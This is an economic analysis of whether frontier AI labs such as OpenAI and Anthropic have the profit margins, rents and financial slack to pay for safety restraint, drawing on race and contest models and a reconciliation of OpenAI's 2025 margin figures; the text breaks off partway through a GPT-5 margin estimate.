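# Can Frontier AI Companies Afford Restraint? Profits, Pricing Power and Safety Spending

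## Margins, rents and financial slack: the terms explained

A frontier lab is a company that trains and sells artificial intelligence models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, get most of their money from customers who pay for their models and from outside investors. Google and Meta also build advanced models, but they can pay for them with advertising revenue.

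Labs can give up revenue or speed for safety by hiring safety researchers, testing a model for longer before release, limiting who can use it, or not releasing it. This restraint costs money, and a lab could pay for it out of any earnings beyond what it needs to stay in business. People disagree about whether the labs have such a surplus, partly because "profit" can mean several different quantities. Anthropic published the prospectus for its share listing in October 2026, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, used it to report both a loss of $80 billion under US accounting rules and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the same half-year. Most of the loss came from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares, which took no cash out of the company.

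### What a lab sells and what it pays for

Labs meter the use of their models in tokens, units of text a few characters long. Software developers buy tokens through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the model, and they usually pay a set price per million tokens. Consumers and office workers more often pay a monthly subscription, and many people use the chatbots for free. Labs also sell through the big cloud companies' online marketplaces. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run these marketplaces, also invest in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and compete with it.

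Computing power is an AI lab's largest cost, and it is used for inference and training. Inference means running a finished model to answer requests, and its cost rises with use. Training means producing the model, including the experiments that lead up to it, and the lab pays for it before selling any of the model's output. The remaining costs are salaries, marketing, offices and lawyers.

### The accounts of an invented lab

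Take a lab with revenue of 100 in a year. It spends 40 on inference, 45 on training and 20 on everything else.

| Line | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | |
| Inference | −40 | |
| Gross profit | 60 | 60% (gross margin) |
| Other costs | −20 | |
| Left before training | 40 | 40% |
| Training | −45 | |
| Operating result | −5 | −5% (operating margin) |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the product. For this lab, that cost is inference, and the gross margin is 60 percent. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including research and training, and here it is negative 5 percent. The same table can therefore support both an investor's claim that the lab is very profitable and a journalist's report that it is losing money.

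The gross margin depends on how the lab classifies the cost of serving free users. Suppose that 10 of the 40 spent on inference goes to serving people who pay nothing. OpenAI's internal measure, the compute margin, deducts only the cost of running models for paying users; by that measure the invented lab keeps 70 percent of its revenue. There is a case for this treatment. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) regard free use as OpenAI's main form of advertising, which would make its cost a marketing expense. But the lab has still spent the 10, so its operating loss is 5 under either treatment.

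Free cash flow is the cash a company takes in from its operations minus its capital spending, which is what it spends on lasting equipment such as chips. If the invented lab pays 8 of its 20 in other costs by giving employees shares, it still has an operating loss of 5, but its operations bring in 3 in cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each now owns a smaller share of the company. If the lab then buys chips for 12, its free cash flow falls to minus 9. Its operating result falls by much less that year, because accountants spread the price of the chips over the years they last.

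Training costs and the revenue they produce also fall in different years. The 45 that the lab spends on training this year goes into a model that it will sell next year. The model it sells now may have cost only 15 to train. Subtracting that 15 from the 40 left before training gives the current model a profit of 25 over its life, in a year when the company as a whole lost 5. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both described their businesses in roughly these terms. Sevilla and colleagues, who think chief executives have an obvious motive to make their businesses look good, set out to test the claim.

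Whether a model makes money depends heavily on how long it stays in demand. The hypothetical model earns 40 a year over its running costs, so it needs four and a half months to repay its upfront cost of 15. If a rival releases something better after four months and the customers leave, the model has lost money. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that depreciates very fast, so the owner must extract its value before a competitor or a successor makes it obsolete. They add that research costs can't be cleanly assigned to one model, since failed experiments and earlier models feed into later ones. Even a model that never repays its costs can attract customers and help a lab raise money for the next.

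### Rent and quasi-rent

Economic rent is a stricter measure than profit of the money a firm could do without. It is what a firm earns above the amount needed to keep its resources in their present use. *The payments perspective*, an article on analyzing firms' resources, gives a 1992 definition by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that sets the threshold at the minimum needed to attract a firm into the industry. That minimum includes a normal return for investors. If the owners of the invented lab have put in 50 and could earn 10 percent elsewhere, the lab earns rent only on profit above 5. With costs unchanged, it would need revenue of 110 to make a profit of 5.

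The 40 left before training looks like rent, because the lab would go on selling its existing model for a good deal less. The English economist Alfred Marshall called this kind of income a quasi-rent in *Principles of Economics* (1890). Investors commit money only if they expect at least the normal rate of return. Once the money has gone into a particular machine, the machine earns what the market allows, and the owner keeps it running as long as it brings in more than the wages and fuel it uses. Marshall observed that an industry can stay fairly active for a year or more while earning little beyond those running costs, but it will eventually die if prices do not also repay the cost of the machines.

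A trained model is like a machine the lab has already bought. The training money is spent, so any revenue above running costs is worth having, but the lab has no reason to pay for another model unless it expects such revenue to cover the cost of training it. A gross margin of 60 percent may therefore do no more than cover the cost of training.

Marshall placed rent and quasi-rent on a continuous scale, which he illustrated with imaginary stones that fall from the sky. If the stones never wear out and nobody can find more, their owners collect rent in the full sense. If the stones are brittle and anyone can quickly get new ones at a steady cost, the income from a stone stays close to interest on that cost. A frontier model that rivals can match within months lies near the brittle end. Sevilla and colleagues mention several things that could move a lab towards the other end, including an algorithmic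 secret, more computing power than competitors, and new training techniques that make it harder for customers to switch.

Whether the invented lab earns a rent depends on which training bill belongs in the calculation. If it could keep its customers by spending 15 a year on training, as it did for the current model, then 25 of its 40 is surplus, or 20 after a normal return to investors. The other 30 it spends on training is a bet on growth that it could call off. But if customers would leave any lab that did not spend 45, then the 45 is a cost of staying in business and the lab earns no rent. The accounts are identical in both cases. Anthropic appears to see itself in the second case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.

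Marshall also worked out what happens when somebody takes a quasi-rent away, and his example carries over to safety costs quite directly. A new tax on printing presses, he argued, would at first change neither the output of printing nor its price. The presses already exist, so the tax would only cut what their owners earn. As the old presses wore out, though, printers would buy fewer new ones, the supply of printing would shrink and its price would rise. Now put a yearly safety charge of 10 on the invented lab's model. The lab still makes 30 over its running costs and goes on selling, so the charge seems painless. When it plans the next model it has to count the 10 as a cost, and it may train a smaller one or wait. Presses last for years. With models the delayed effect could arrive within months. (People who would like AI development to go more slowly may see that effect as a benefit.)

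Another company may also take some of the money before the lab can spend it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) define an asset's quasi-rent as its value minus its salvage value, which is what it is worth in its next best use to another renter. If the invented lab's model yields 40 a year in the lab's own hands and another company would pay 10 a year for it, the quasi-rent is 30. They argue that the more specialised an asset is, the more a business partner can gain by opportunistic behaviour once the owner depends on that partner. A cloud company that supplies a lab's chips and also sells the lab's tokens is well placed to ask for better terms, which would leave the lab with less to spend on safety.

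### Pricing power

Pricing power is the ability to keep price above marginal cost without losing most customers, where marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit. The usual measure is the Lerner index, which the economist Abba Lerner formalised in 1934. With P for price and MC for marginal cost, it is

L = (P − MC) / P

An index of zero means the firm has no pricing power, and the index approaches 1 as marginal cost becomes negligible relative to price. It tends to be higher where customers react less to price.

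Suppose the invented lab earns its 100 by selling ten batches of tokens at 10 each. Inference costs 40, or 4 a batch, so the index is (10 − 4) / 10 = 0.6, the same as the gross margin. The two match only because average and marginal cost are equal in this simple example. If a quarter of the inference bill is spent on free users, one more paid batch costs 3 and the index is 0.7. If all the lab's chips are busy and it must rent extra capacity at short notice for 7 to serve one more batch, the index is 0.3. Outsiders rarely know which of these situations a lab is in.

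A firm can have a high index and earn no rent. If the invented lab sold ten batches at its marginal cost of 4, it would take in 40 against costs of 105 and lose 65. To break even, it must charge 10.5 per batch, which gives an index of about 0.62. Any business with heavy fixed costs has to price well above marginal cost to survive, so the index measures a firm's pricing power but not whether it has money left after covering all its costs.

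### Three sources of slack

Financial slack is money that a firm can spend on something other than survival and competition without endangering itself. Current profit is the most obvious source, though the invented lab has none. Profit renews each year, and a firm can spend it without asking anyone for more money.

The lab may still have cash from investors. With 60 in the bank, it could add 10 a year to its safety budget and run a yearly deficit of 15 for four years. Labs do raise money on a very large scale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) covers the most visible example. But cash runs down, and investors expect a return on it. The lab may also have promised it to others. Fried notes that many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, whereas its computing contracts run for years and include minimum payments.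 Suppose the invented lab owes its 40 for computing whether or not it uses the capacity. If half its revenue disappears, it takes in 50, still pays 105, and uses up nearly all of its 60 within a year. Such a lab needs much of its apparent slack to cover a bad year.

The remaining source of slack is the freedom to raise prices. If the invented lab raises its price from 10 to 11 and keeps every customer, its loss of 5 becomes a profit of 5. Each batch now brings in 7 above inference costs instead of 6, so the lab is better off as long as it keeps more than six-sevenths of its sales. If it loses a third of them, its loss grows to about 18. A lab has this slack only if it has been holding its price below the most profitable level, perhaps to win customers. A firm already charging the most profitable price has none, however high its Lerner index, because any further increase would reduce its profit.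 Fried describes an investment in Anthropic as partly a bet that its models will stay good enough to justify premium prices while cheaper alternatives improve.

### Spending money and giving up revenue

Restraint affects a lab's accounts in two ways. The first is spending on safety researchers, computing power for their experiments, outside testing, or filters that check a model's output. If the invented lab spends 5 more on these, its loss grows from 5 to 10. Managers can set this spending in advance and cut it later.

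A lab can also give up revenue by delaying a release, limiting a model, withholding it or turning a customer away. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The cost of such a decision is harder to know beforehand. Suppose a delay costs the invented lab 20 in sales. If it saves 8 on inference, it is 12 worse off and its loss is 17. If it has to pay for the computing power regardless, it saves nothing and its loss is 25. Customers who went elsewhere during the delay may not come back, which would reduce sales in later years.

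A high gross margin therefore gives a lab more money to spend on safety, but it also makes each lost sale more expensive. At a margin of 60 percent, giving up 10 in revenue costs the lab 6 in gross profit, compared with 2 at a margin of 20 percent. The invented lab's operating loss is poor evidence that it cannot afford to slow down, because it spends 45 on training and would report a profit of 25 for the year if it postponed 30 of that for safety's sake. However, it might not be able to afford losing customers afterwards if its rivals kept going.

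A lab with ample slack may still decline to use it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This lets its directors accept a lower profit but doesn't require them to give up any particular amount. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that Anthropic still holds most of the money it has raised, and that it will not slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too.

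## Economic theory: when profit gives a firm room for restraint

Economists have a standard reason to doubt that a firm in a competitive industry can afford restraint. When an industry earns more than a normal return and anyone can enter it, new firms undercut the existing ones until price falls to average cost. Average cost here includes a normal return to investors, so firms have no profit above that return to spend on restraint.

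To cover its costs and a normal return, the invented lab needs revenue of 110, or 11 for each of its ten batches of tokens. Suppose many labs have identical costs and models, so that entry pushes the price down to 11. If one lab spends an extra 5 a year on safety, it needs to charge 11.5, but its customers can get the same product elsewhere for 11. If it keeps charging 11, its revenue falls 5 short of what it needs every year, until its investors stop funding it. If a law makes every lab spend the extra 5, the price eventually rises to 11.5, as with Marshall's tax on printing presses, and customers pay for the safety work.

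The argument assumes that the labs' products are identical, no lab has a lead, buyers don't value safety, and new firms can enter the market freely. None of these assumptions is quite true of frontier AI.

### When the assumptions fail

If models differ, some customers will stay with a lab that raises its price. This gives the lab pricing power, but not necessarily a rent. The economist Edward Chamberlin showed in the 1930s that newcomers selling their own variants can take customers from such firms until the profits are gone. A lab in that position cannot recover an extra fixed cost of 5 by changing its price.

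A technical lead gives a lab more room for restraint. Suppose one lab has a technique that lets it supply a batch for 9, including training and a normal return, while its rivals need 11. It can charge just under 11 and earn nearly 20 a year in extra profit. It could spend 5 of that on safety every year until its rivals learned the technique.

Entry to frontier AI is also expensive. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) argues that the cost of frontier models is rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers. But having few rivals does not guarantee high prices. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that price wars often bring prices close to marginal cost. For a lab with a large training bill, marginal cost is far below average cost.

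Buyers who value safety change the argument most, because the lab then needs no slack. If customers will pay 0.5 more per batch for a safer model, the higher price covers the extra 5. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept that markets often reward safe products but doubt that the reward is large enough in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people it might harm never bought it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly attributes drug makers' caution to strict approval rules, liability, and patients and doctors who prefer proven products, and finds these pressures weak or missing in AI. A commentary from the Civitas Institute is more hopeful about competition, citing published research on model behavior and California's disclosure law, SB 53, as signs that buyers are becoming better informed. Better information should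 help with harms to buyers, but it does less about harms to everyone else, since even a fully informed customer has little reason to pay to protect strangers.

Competition can even raise safety spending when accidents cost the firm money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers. Safety training reduces such accidents, which lowers the agency's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals. Each agency therefore tends to spend more on safety than would maximize the agencies' combined profits. In the main version of the model, the provider bears no accident costs and benefits from safety only through the fees it can negotiate. Because it collects only part of the value of its safety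 work, it may invest too little. Frontier labs are usually the provider in this arrangement. The model covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers could hardly make the lab pay for.

### How a race uses up rents

Labs also compete to have the best model, and this can consume their profits even where prices stay high. Economists often represent such a race with a contest named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. Firms spend money to win a prize V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends x and all firms together spend X, its expected profit is

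(x / X) · V − x

The firm raises its spending until one more unit adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings. That happens when V(X − x) / X² = 1. With n identical firms, X is n times x, and the equation gives

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Each firm wins with probability 1/n, so it expects V/n from the prize and keeps V/n² after paying for the race. For a prize of 100:

| Firms | Each spends | All spend | Each keeps |
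|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

If every firm also had to spend 5 on safety, two firms would still make a profit of 20 each, but five firms would each lose 1. Whether labs can afford safety work therefore depends heavily on the number of serious competitors, even when the market is equally valuable.

A larger prize raises both profit and racing effort. If V doubles to 200, two firms each spend 50 and expect a profit of 50. They spend more because each unit of spending now improves their chance of winning a prize worth twice as much. So a rise in the labs' expected profits is no reason to expect them to slow down. The higher profit also may not last if other firms can join. Suppose it costs 4 to enter the race. A prize of 100 attracts five firms, and each expects to have 4 left after its racing spending, which just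 covers the entry cost. A prize of 400 attracts ten firms, and each spends 36 on racing and again expects only to break even.

The firms would do better to agree on a slower race. If two firms each cut their spending from 25 to 15, their chances of winning stay equal and each can expect to keep 35. But if one raises its spending to about 24, it can expect to keep 37.5. Both firms therefore have a reason to break the agreement unless it can be enforced.

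The Tullock contest is only one way to model a race. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) uses an all-pay contest, the general term for a competition in which the losers also pay. In some models, teams give up safety instead of money. An early example is *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which measures how much they mind a rival's success. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

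If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, every team chooses

s = μ / (en)

whenever that is below 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. (These happen to be the shares of the prize that two and five firms use up in the Tullock contest.) If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by enmity. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5. The lead does the work that slack might be expected to do: it is the amount of speed the leader can give up without losing. A team's bank balance plays no part.

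In both kinds of race the prize is fixed, so a firm can gain only at a rival's expense. In practice, training also produces better models, which customers may pay more for, so a lab with no competitors might still spend heavily. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates how much a monopolist would spend on training a language model. It assumes that each potential customer has no use for the product below a certain quality. Using more data and a larger model raises quality, but with diminishing returns. The most profitable training budget depends on how many new uses each improvement makes possible.

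If customers' willingness to pay rises in direct proportion to quality, the most profitable training budget could grow by a factor of up to 7.6 a year, given recent improvements in hardware and algorithms. If willingness to pay rises only with the logarithm of quality, so that each doubling of quality adds the same amount, the limit is a factor of about 4.1. Hao and Merrill compare these limits with an estimate that training compute grows fivefold a year, and conclude that this growth is too fast to be profitable in the logarithmic case.

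That conclusion looks shaky. Their limits apply to spending in dollars, whereas the fivefold figure measures computation. They assume that a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computation each year, so fivefold growth in computation means spending grows by about 3.65 times, which is within both limits. The limits are also ceilings on growth, so they don't show what level of spending is right today. But the economic model does give a reason to doubt that ending competition would by itself slow the labs down, because a monopolist still has a motive to train better models if customers pay well for them.

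### Ability and incentive

A lab's ability to pay for a delay and its incentive to do so depend on different things. Let C be the cash a delay would cost and S the lab's slack. The lab can afford the delay if

C ≤ S

It has a reason to delay if

pW + m > d + qG

The left side shows the benefits of the delay. The delay lowers the chance of a disaster by p, and the lab itself would lose W in a disaster. The people who run the lab would also give up m in profit for safety for its own sake. The right side shows the losses. The lab forgoes d in profit during the delay, and its chance of holding a lead worth G afterwards falls by q.

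Suppose the delay cuts the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points and the lab would lose 500 in a disaster, so pW is 15, and suppose for now that m is zero. The lab loses 12 in profit during the delay. It also becomes 10 percentage points less likely to hold a lead worth 300, so qG, the expected loss to rivals, is 30. The lab would therefore give up 42 to gain 15. It won't delay whether it has 60 or 600 in the bank, because S does not appear in this comparison. Extra cash doesn't reduce qG, but if the rivals delayed for the same length of time, qG would fall to zero and the lab would give up 12 to gain 15.

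Higher profits don't necessarily lead the lab to delay either. If the business becomes twice as profitable, W, d and G all double, and the lab would give up 84 to gain 30 by delaying. Suppose its managers care enough about safety to sacrifice 30 in profit. Before profits doubled, they would have delayed, because the gain of 15 plus the 30 they would sacrifice exceeded the 42 they would give up. Afterwards, the same sum is only 60, less than 84, so they would not delay unless they had also become willing to sacrifice more.

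Choi and colleagues formalize the same kind of comparison with two firms that can each release a product now or test it and release it later. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe product. An unsafe product makes the firm liable for an amount that may be less than the harm to society. The firms split the market equally if they release at the same time, but a firm that releases first keeps a share k, larger than half, after its rival enters.

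Suppose a product has a one-in-five chance of being unsafe, earns 1 if it is safe and incurs a liability of 4.5 if it is not. Releasing it early loses 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.5 = −0.1). If testing would reveal every flaw, the two firms would earn more combined by waiting. But the first to release gains an advantage, which depends on k. Suppose also that the two products' risks are moderately correlated and later profits count as much as early ones. If k is 70 percent, releasing first adds 0.144 in later profit, more than the expected loss of 0.1, and each firm releases early whatever the other does. At 55 percent the gain is only 0.036 and both wait. At 60 percent it is 0.072, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If both release early in that case, they share the loss, so each loses only 0.05 on average and would rather release than be left behind.

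The model of Choi and colleagues contains no cash reserves, so a firm that could easily survive a delay releases early for the same reason as one that couldn't. Competition can also lead a firm to delay. When testing is unreliable and the two products have similar flaws, a firm may hold back and let its rival take the risk of finding out whether the technology is safe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much risk reduction a lab would demand before accepting one more month of delay. In this model a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all of them. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ for how much an early arrival helps to win it, the required reduction is

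Nr + κ(N − 1)π

For three labs, this comes to a fall of 8.3 percent a month in cumulative hazard, the running total of catastrophe risk. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 is the value of better odds in the race. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab would gain or lose ground, and a reduction of 0.25 percent would be enough.

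In Gan's simulation, racing labs get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. If the labs still chose separately but speed no longer helped them win the prize, the chance would be 12 percent. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes racing labs put half their computing power into research, so these inputs guaranteed that the race would look important.

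Gan's simulation of a safety requirement is more relevant to what money can buy. When every lab must raise the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs respond by raising the research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. This shift is easier for the simulated labs than for a company that has to pay its bills, because their objective doesn't include revenue from customers.

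### What rivals do, and what extra money does

A lab that slows down would lose less if its rivals slowed down too, but economists' models differ on whether they would. In the Tullock contest with three firms, if one firm cuts its spending from 22 to 10, the other two each raise theirs from about 22 to 24. In Gan's baseline, rivals ignore a small slowdown by one lab and partly match a large one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more optimistic. According to a summary of their work from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them teach, a lab's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too.

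*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-maximizing firms that can watch each other and change their pace of development at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm's technology gets too far ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can sustain a slower pace out of self-interest. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what they expect of each other.

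In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience makes restraint easier to sustain. Financial reserves might therefore help, because they let a lab wait when it would otherwise need revenue this year to pay its suppliers. This extends their argument, since their model does not include a budget.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint becomes harder when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. The results differ mostly because of timing. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, and they choose a lower one if they know a rival is close behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep reacting to each other, so being watched can deter a firm from speeding up.

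Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closest to asking what happens when labs get richer. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to be the first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always brings this AI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the outcome safer, because they spend more on safety as well as speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses, and firms race even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

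This answer to whether profits buy safety depends on how the model divides up a firm's choices. A simpler model in the web article *Safety and performance with competing managers* has two identical players buying safety and performance at the same price. When that price rises, they buy less of both. Cheaper computing power would then make AI models both safer and more capable. Other economic models rule out this effect. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, safety knowledge grows at the same fixed rate for both players, so neither can buy more of it.

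A little experimental evidence fits the models in which position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also reacted to the opponent's earlier choices. A game like this is very different from a company board's decisions, but if the result carries over, a rich lab that had fallen behind might take more risks than a poorer lab that was ahead.

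Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely: companies trust one another, they gain a lot from cooperating, a company loses little if others don't match its restraint, a company gains little by cheating, and all of them would suffer badly if they all cheated. Slack mainly helps with the third condition, because a lab with reserves can survive a few months of lost sales, while one that is close to running out of cash may not. It does not reduce the gain from cheating. Askell and colleagues also point out that being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where that is true, a lab gives up less by waiting and needs less slack.

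### Who decides how slack is spent

Slack could also change m, the profit that managers are willing to give up for safety. Most race models set m to zero by assuming that firms care only about winning or making money. Askell and colleagues make this assumption deliberately, as a worst case. They say they do not find it plausible, and labs do occasionally hold a model back.

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, describes a company as a coalition of managers, workers, investors and others who want different things. They defined organizational slack as the difference between a company's resources and the payments it must make to keep these people from leaving. Slack builds up in good years, and some of it goes to higher pay, larger departments and projects that the company would drop if its budget were tight. The company cuts back on these in bad years,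 which protects its core business.

A safety team could do well in such a company while money is plentiful, because it can get funding without proving that its work will be profitable. But it competes with every other department for that money, and its budget is vulnerable when sales fall. Cyert and March's account also explains extra spending better than it explains giving up revenue, since a manager can quietly approve ten more safety researchers, but nobody can postpone the company's main product for six months without being noticed.

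The economist Michael Jensen was more critical of spare cash in a 1986 article on the agency costs of free cash flow. He defined free cash flow more narrowly than accountants do, as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn at least its cost of capital. Shareholders would like this cash returned to them, but managers often prefer to keep it because a bigger company brings them more power and usually more pay. Jensen's main example was the oil industry around 1980, when companies with excess cash kept exploring for oil at a loss and bought businesses they knew little about. He thought debt could help, because interest payments leave managers with less cash to waste.

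A public-spirited manager might use the same discretion to pay for safety work that shareholders consider excessive. If Jensen is right, however, managers with spare cash tend to spend it on growth, which at a frontier lab would probably mean a larger training run. By his definition, a lab may have no free cash flow, however high its gross margin, if it expects the next model to repay whatever it can spend on it.

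Jensen also observed that a company that funds projects from its own earnings avoids the scrutiny of raising new capital. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on investors, who can ask why a lab wants money for a model it does not intend to sell. A lab that earned enough to do without their money would have more freedom to slow down, but also to build the next model faster. Studies of profitable firms in other industries offer some evidence on how managers tend to use such freedom.

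## Company accounts: the gross margin on serving models

Any surplus at a frontier lab has to come from the revenue left after it pays to run its models for customers. The evidence on how much is left is uneven. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 leaked, and Anthropic published official figures when it prepared to list its shares, but both companies combine costs that an outsider would want to see separately. Journalists have obtained other margins from internal figures and company projections, and analysts have made their own estimates. Reported margins for OpenAI in 2025 alone range from 33 to 70 percent. The figures differ mostly because they leave out different costs.

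### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

The independent journalist Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had not filed them with the US securities regulator. TechSpot gives the main lines: revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Cost of revenue is the accountants' term for the direct cost of delivering what a company sells, so the gross margin is

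(13.07 − 7.5) / 13.07 = 43%

The same calculation for 2024, when OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.65 billion, gives a gross margin of 28 percent. By this measure, its margin rose substantially in a year when its revenue more than tripled.

The Information reports that OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, below the company's forecast of 46 percent, because cloud server costs grew faster than revenue. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) describes a rise in compute margin, which ignores the cost of free users, from about 35 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent at the end of that year and 70 percent in October 2025. The October figure came from one unnamed person, and OpenAI would not discuss it.

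### Free users and Microsoft's share

Free use explains much of the gap. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only about 50 million paid. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users. That leaves roughly $4 billion spent on users who paid nothing, or about $5 each for the year.

OpenAI probably books the $4 billion cost of serving free users as marketing. Sevilla and colleagues inferred this from two conflicting reports. One put OpenAI's sales and marketing spending for 2024 at $300 million. A later one put spending for the first half of 2025 at $2 billion and described this as nearly double the total for 2024, implying a 2024 total of about $1 billion. The two 2024 figures are consistent if the later report included free use and the earlier one did not. The leaked accounts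 support this reading, with sales and marketing at $1.11 billion in 2024 and $5.73 billion in 2025. Without the $4 billion for free users, the 2025 figure drops to about $1.7 billion, or 13 percent of revenue, which is unremarkable for a large software company.

If OpenAI counts the cost of free use as marketing, its $7.5 billion cost of revenue looks too high, because inference for paying users explains only $4.5 billion of it. Revenue-share payments to Microsoft could account for most of the rest. Under a deal signed in 2019, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly about 20 percent, though neither company has confirmed the rate. That would be $2.6 billion for 2025, and accounting rules would normally place it in cost of revenue. About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft, as capefearadvisors notes, but Microsoft is also OpenAI's largest supplier of computing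 power, and the figure doesn't separate payments for computing from the revenue share.

The different margins for 2025 then line up as follows.

| Deducted from revenue of $13.07 billion | Cost ($ billion) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| Cost of revenue in the accounts | 7.5 | 43% |
| All inference, including free users | about 8.8 | 33% |
| All inference plus a 20 percent share for Microsoft | about 11.4 | 13% |

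The top row is an average for the year, and it is consistent with a compute margin that rose from 52 percent at the start of the year to 70 percent by October. The reconciliation also helps explain the opposing trends. If we subtract 20 percent of revenue from the accounts' cost of revenue in both years, the margin rises from 48 percent in 2024 to 63 percent in 2025. OpenAI was earning a higher margin on paying customers while the cost of serving free users grew. This reconciliation combines leaked accounts with press reports and could be off by several percentage points, but it doesn't require any of the sources to be wrong.

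Sevilla and colleagues leave Microsoft's share out of their own margins because it divides the proceeds of the business and is not a cost of running models. That is sensible for judging whether AI models in general can make money. It is less helpful for judging what OpenAI can afford, since the company can't spend money on safety after handing it to Microsoft. (Microsoft passes some revenue back to OpenAI, so the 13 percent in the bottom row is probably too low.)

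### Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues also tried to work out the margin during the commercial life of one model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 and replaced with GPT-5.2 on December 11. OpenAI's costs and revenue are known only for the whole company, so the study covers everything it sold in those four months, including older models, ChatGPT subscriptions and the API.

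They began with revenue. OpenAI had its first billion-dollar month in July and ended the year at about $1.7 billion a month. Smooth growth between those points gives an average of about $1.5 billion, or $6.1 billion over the period. For inference, they took the reported 33 percent margin for the whole of 2025, which implies spending of $8.8 billion, and assigned part of it to GPT-5's four months in proportion to revenue:

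(6.1 / 13.1) × 8.8 = 4.1

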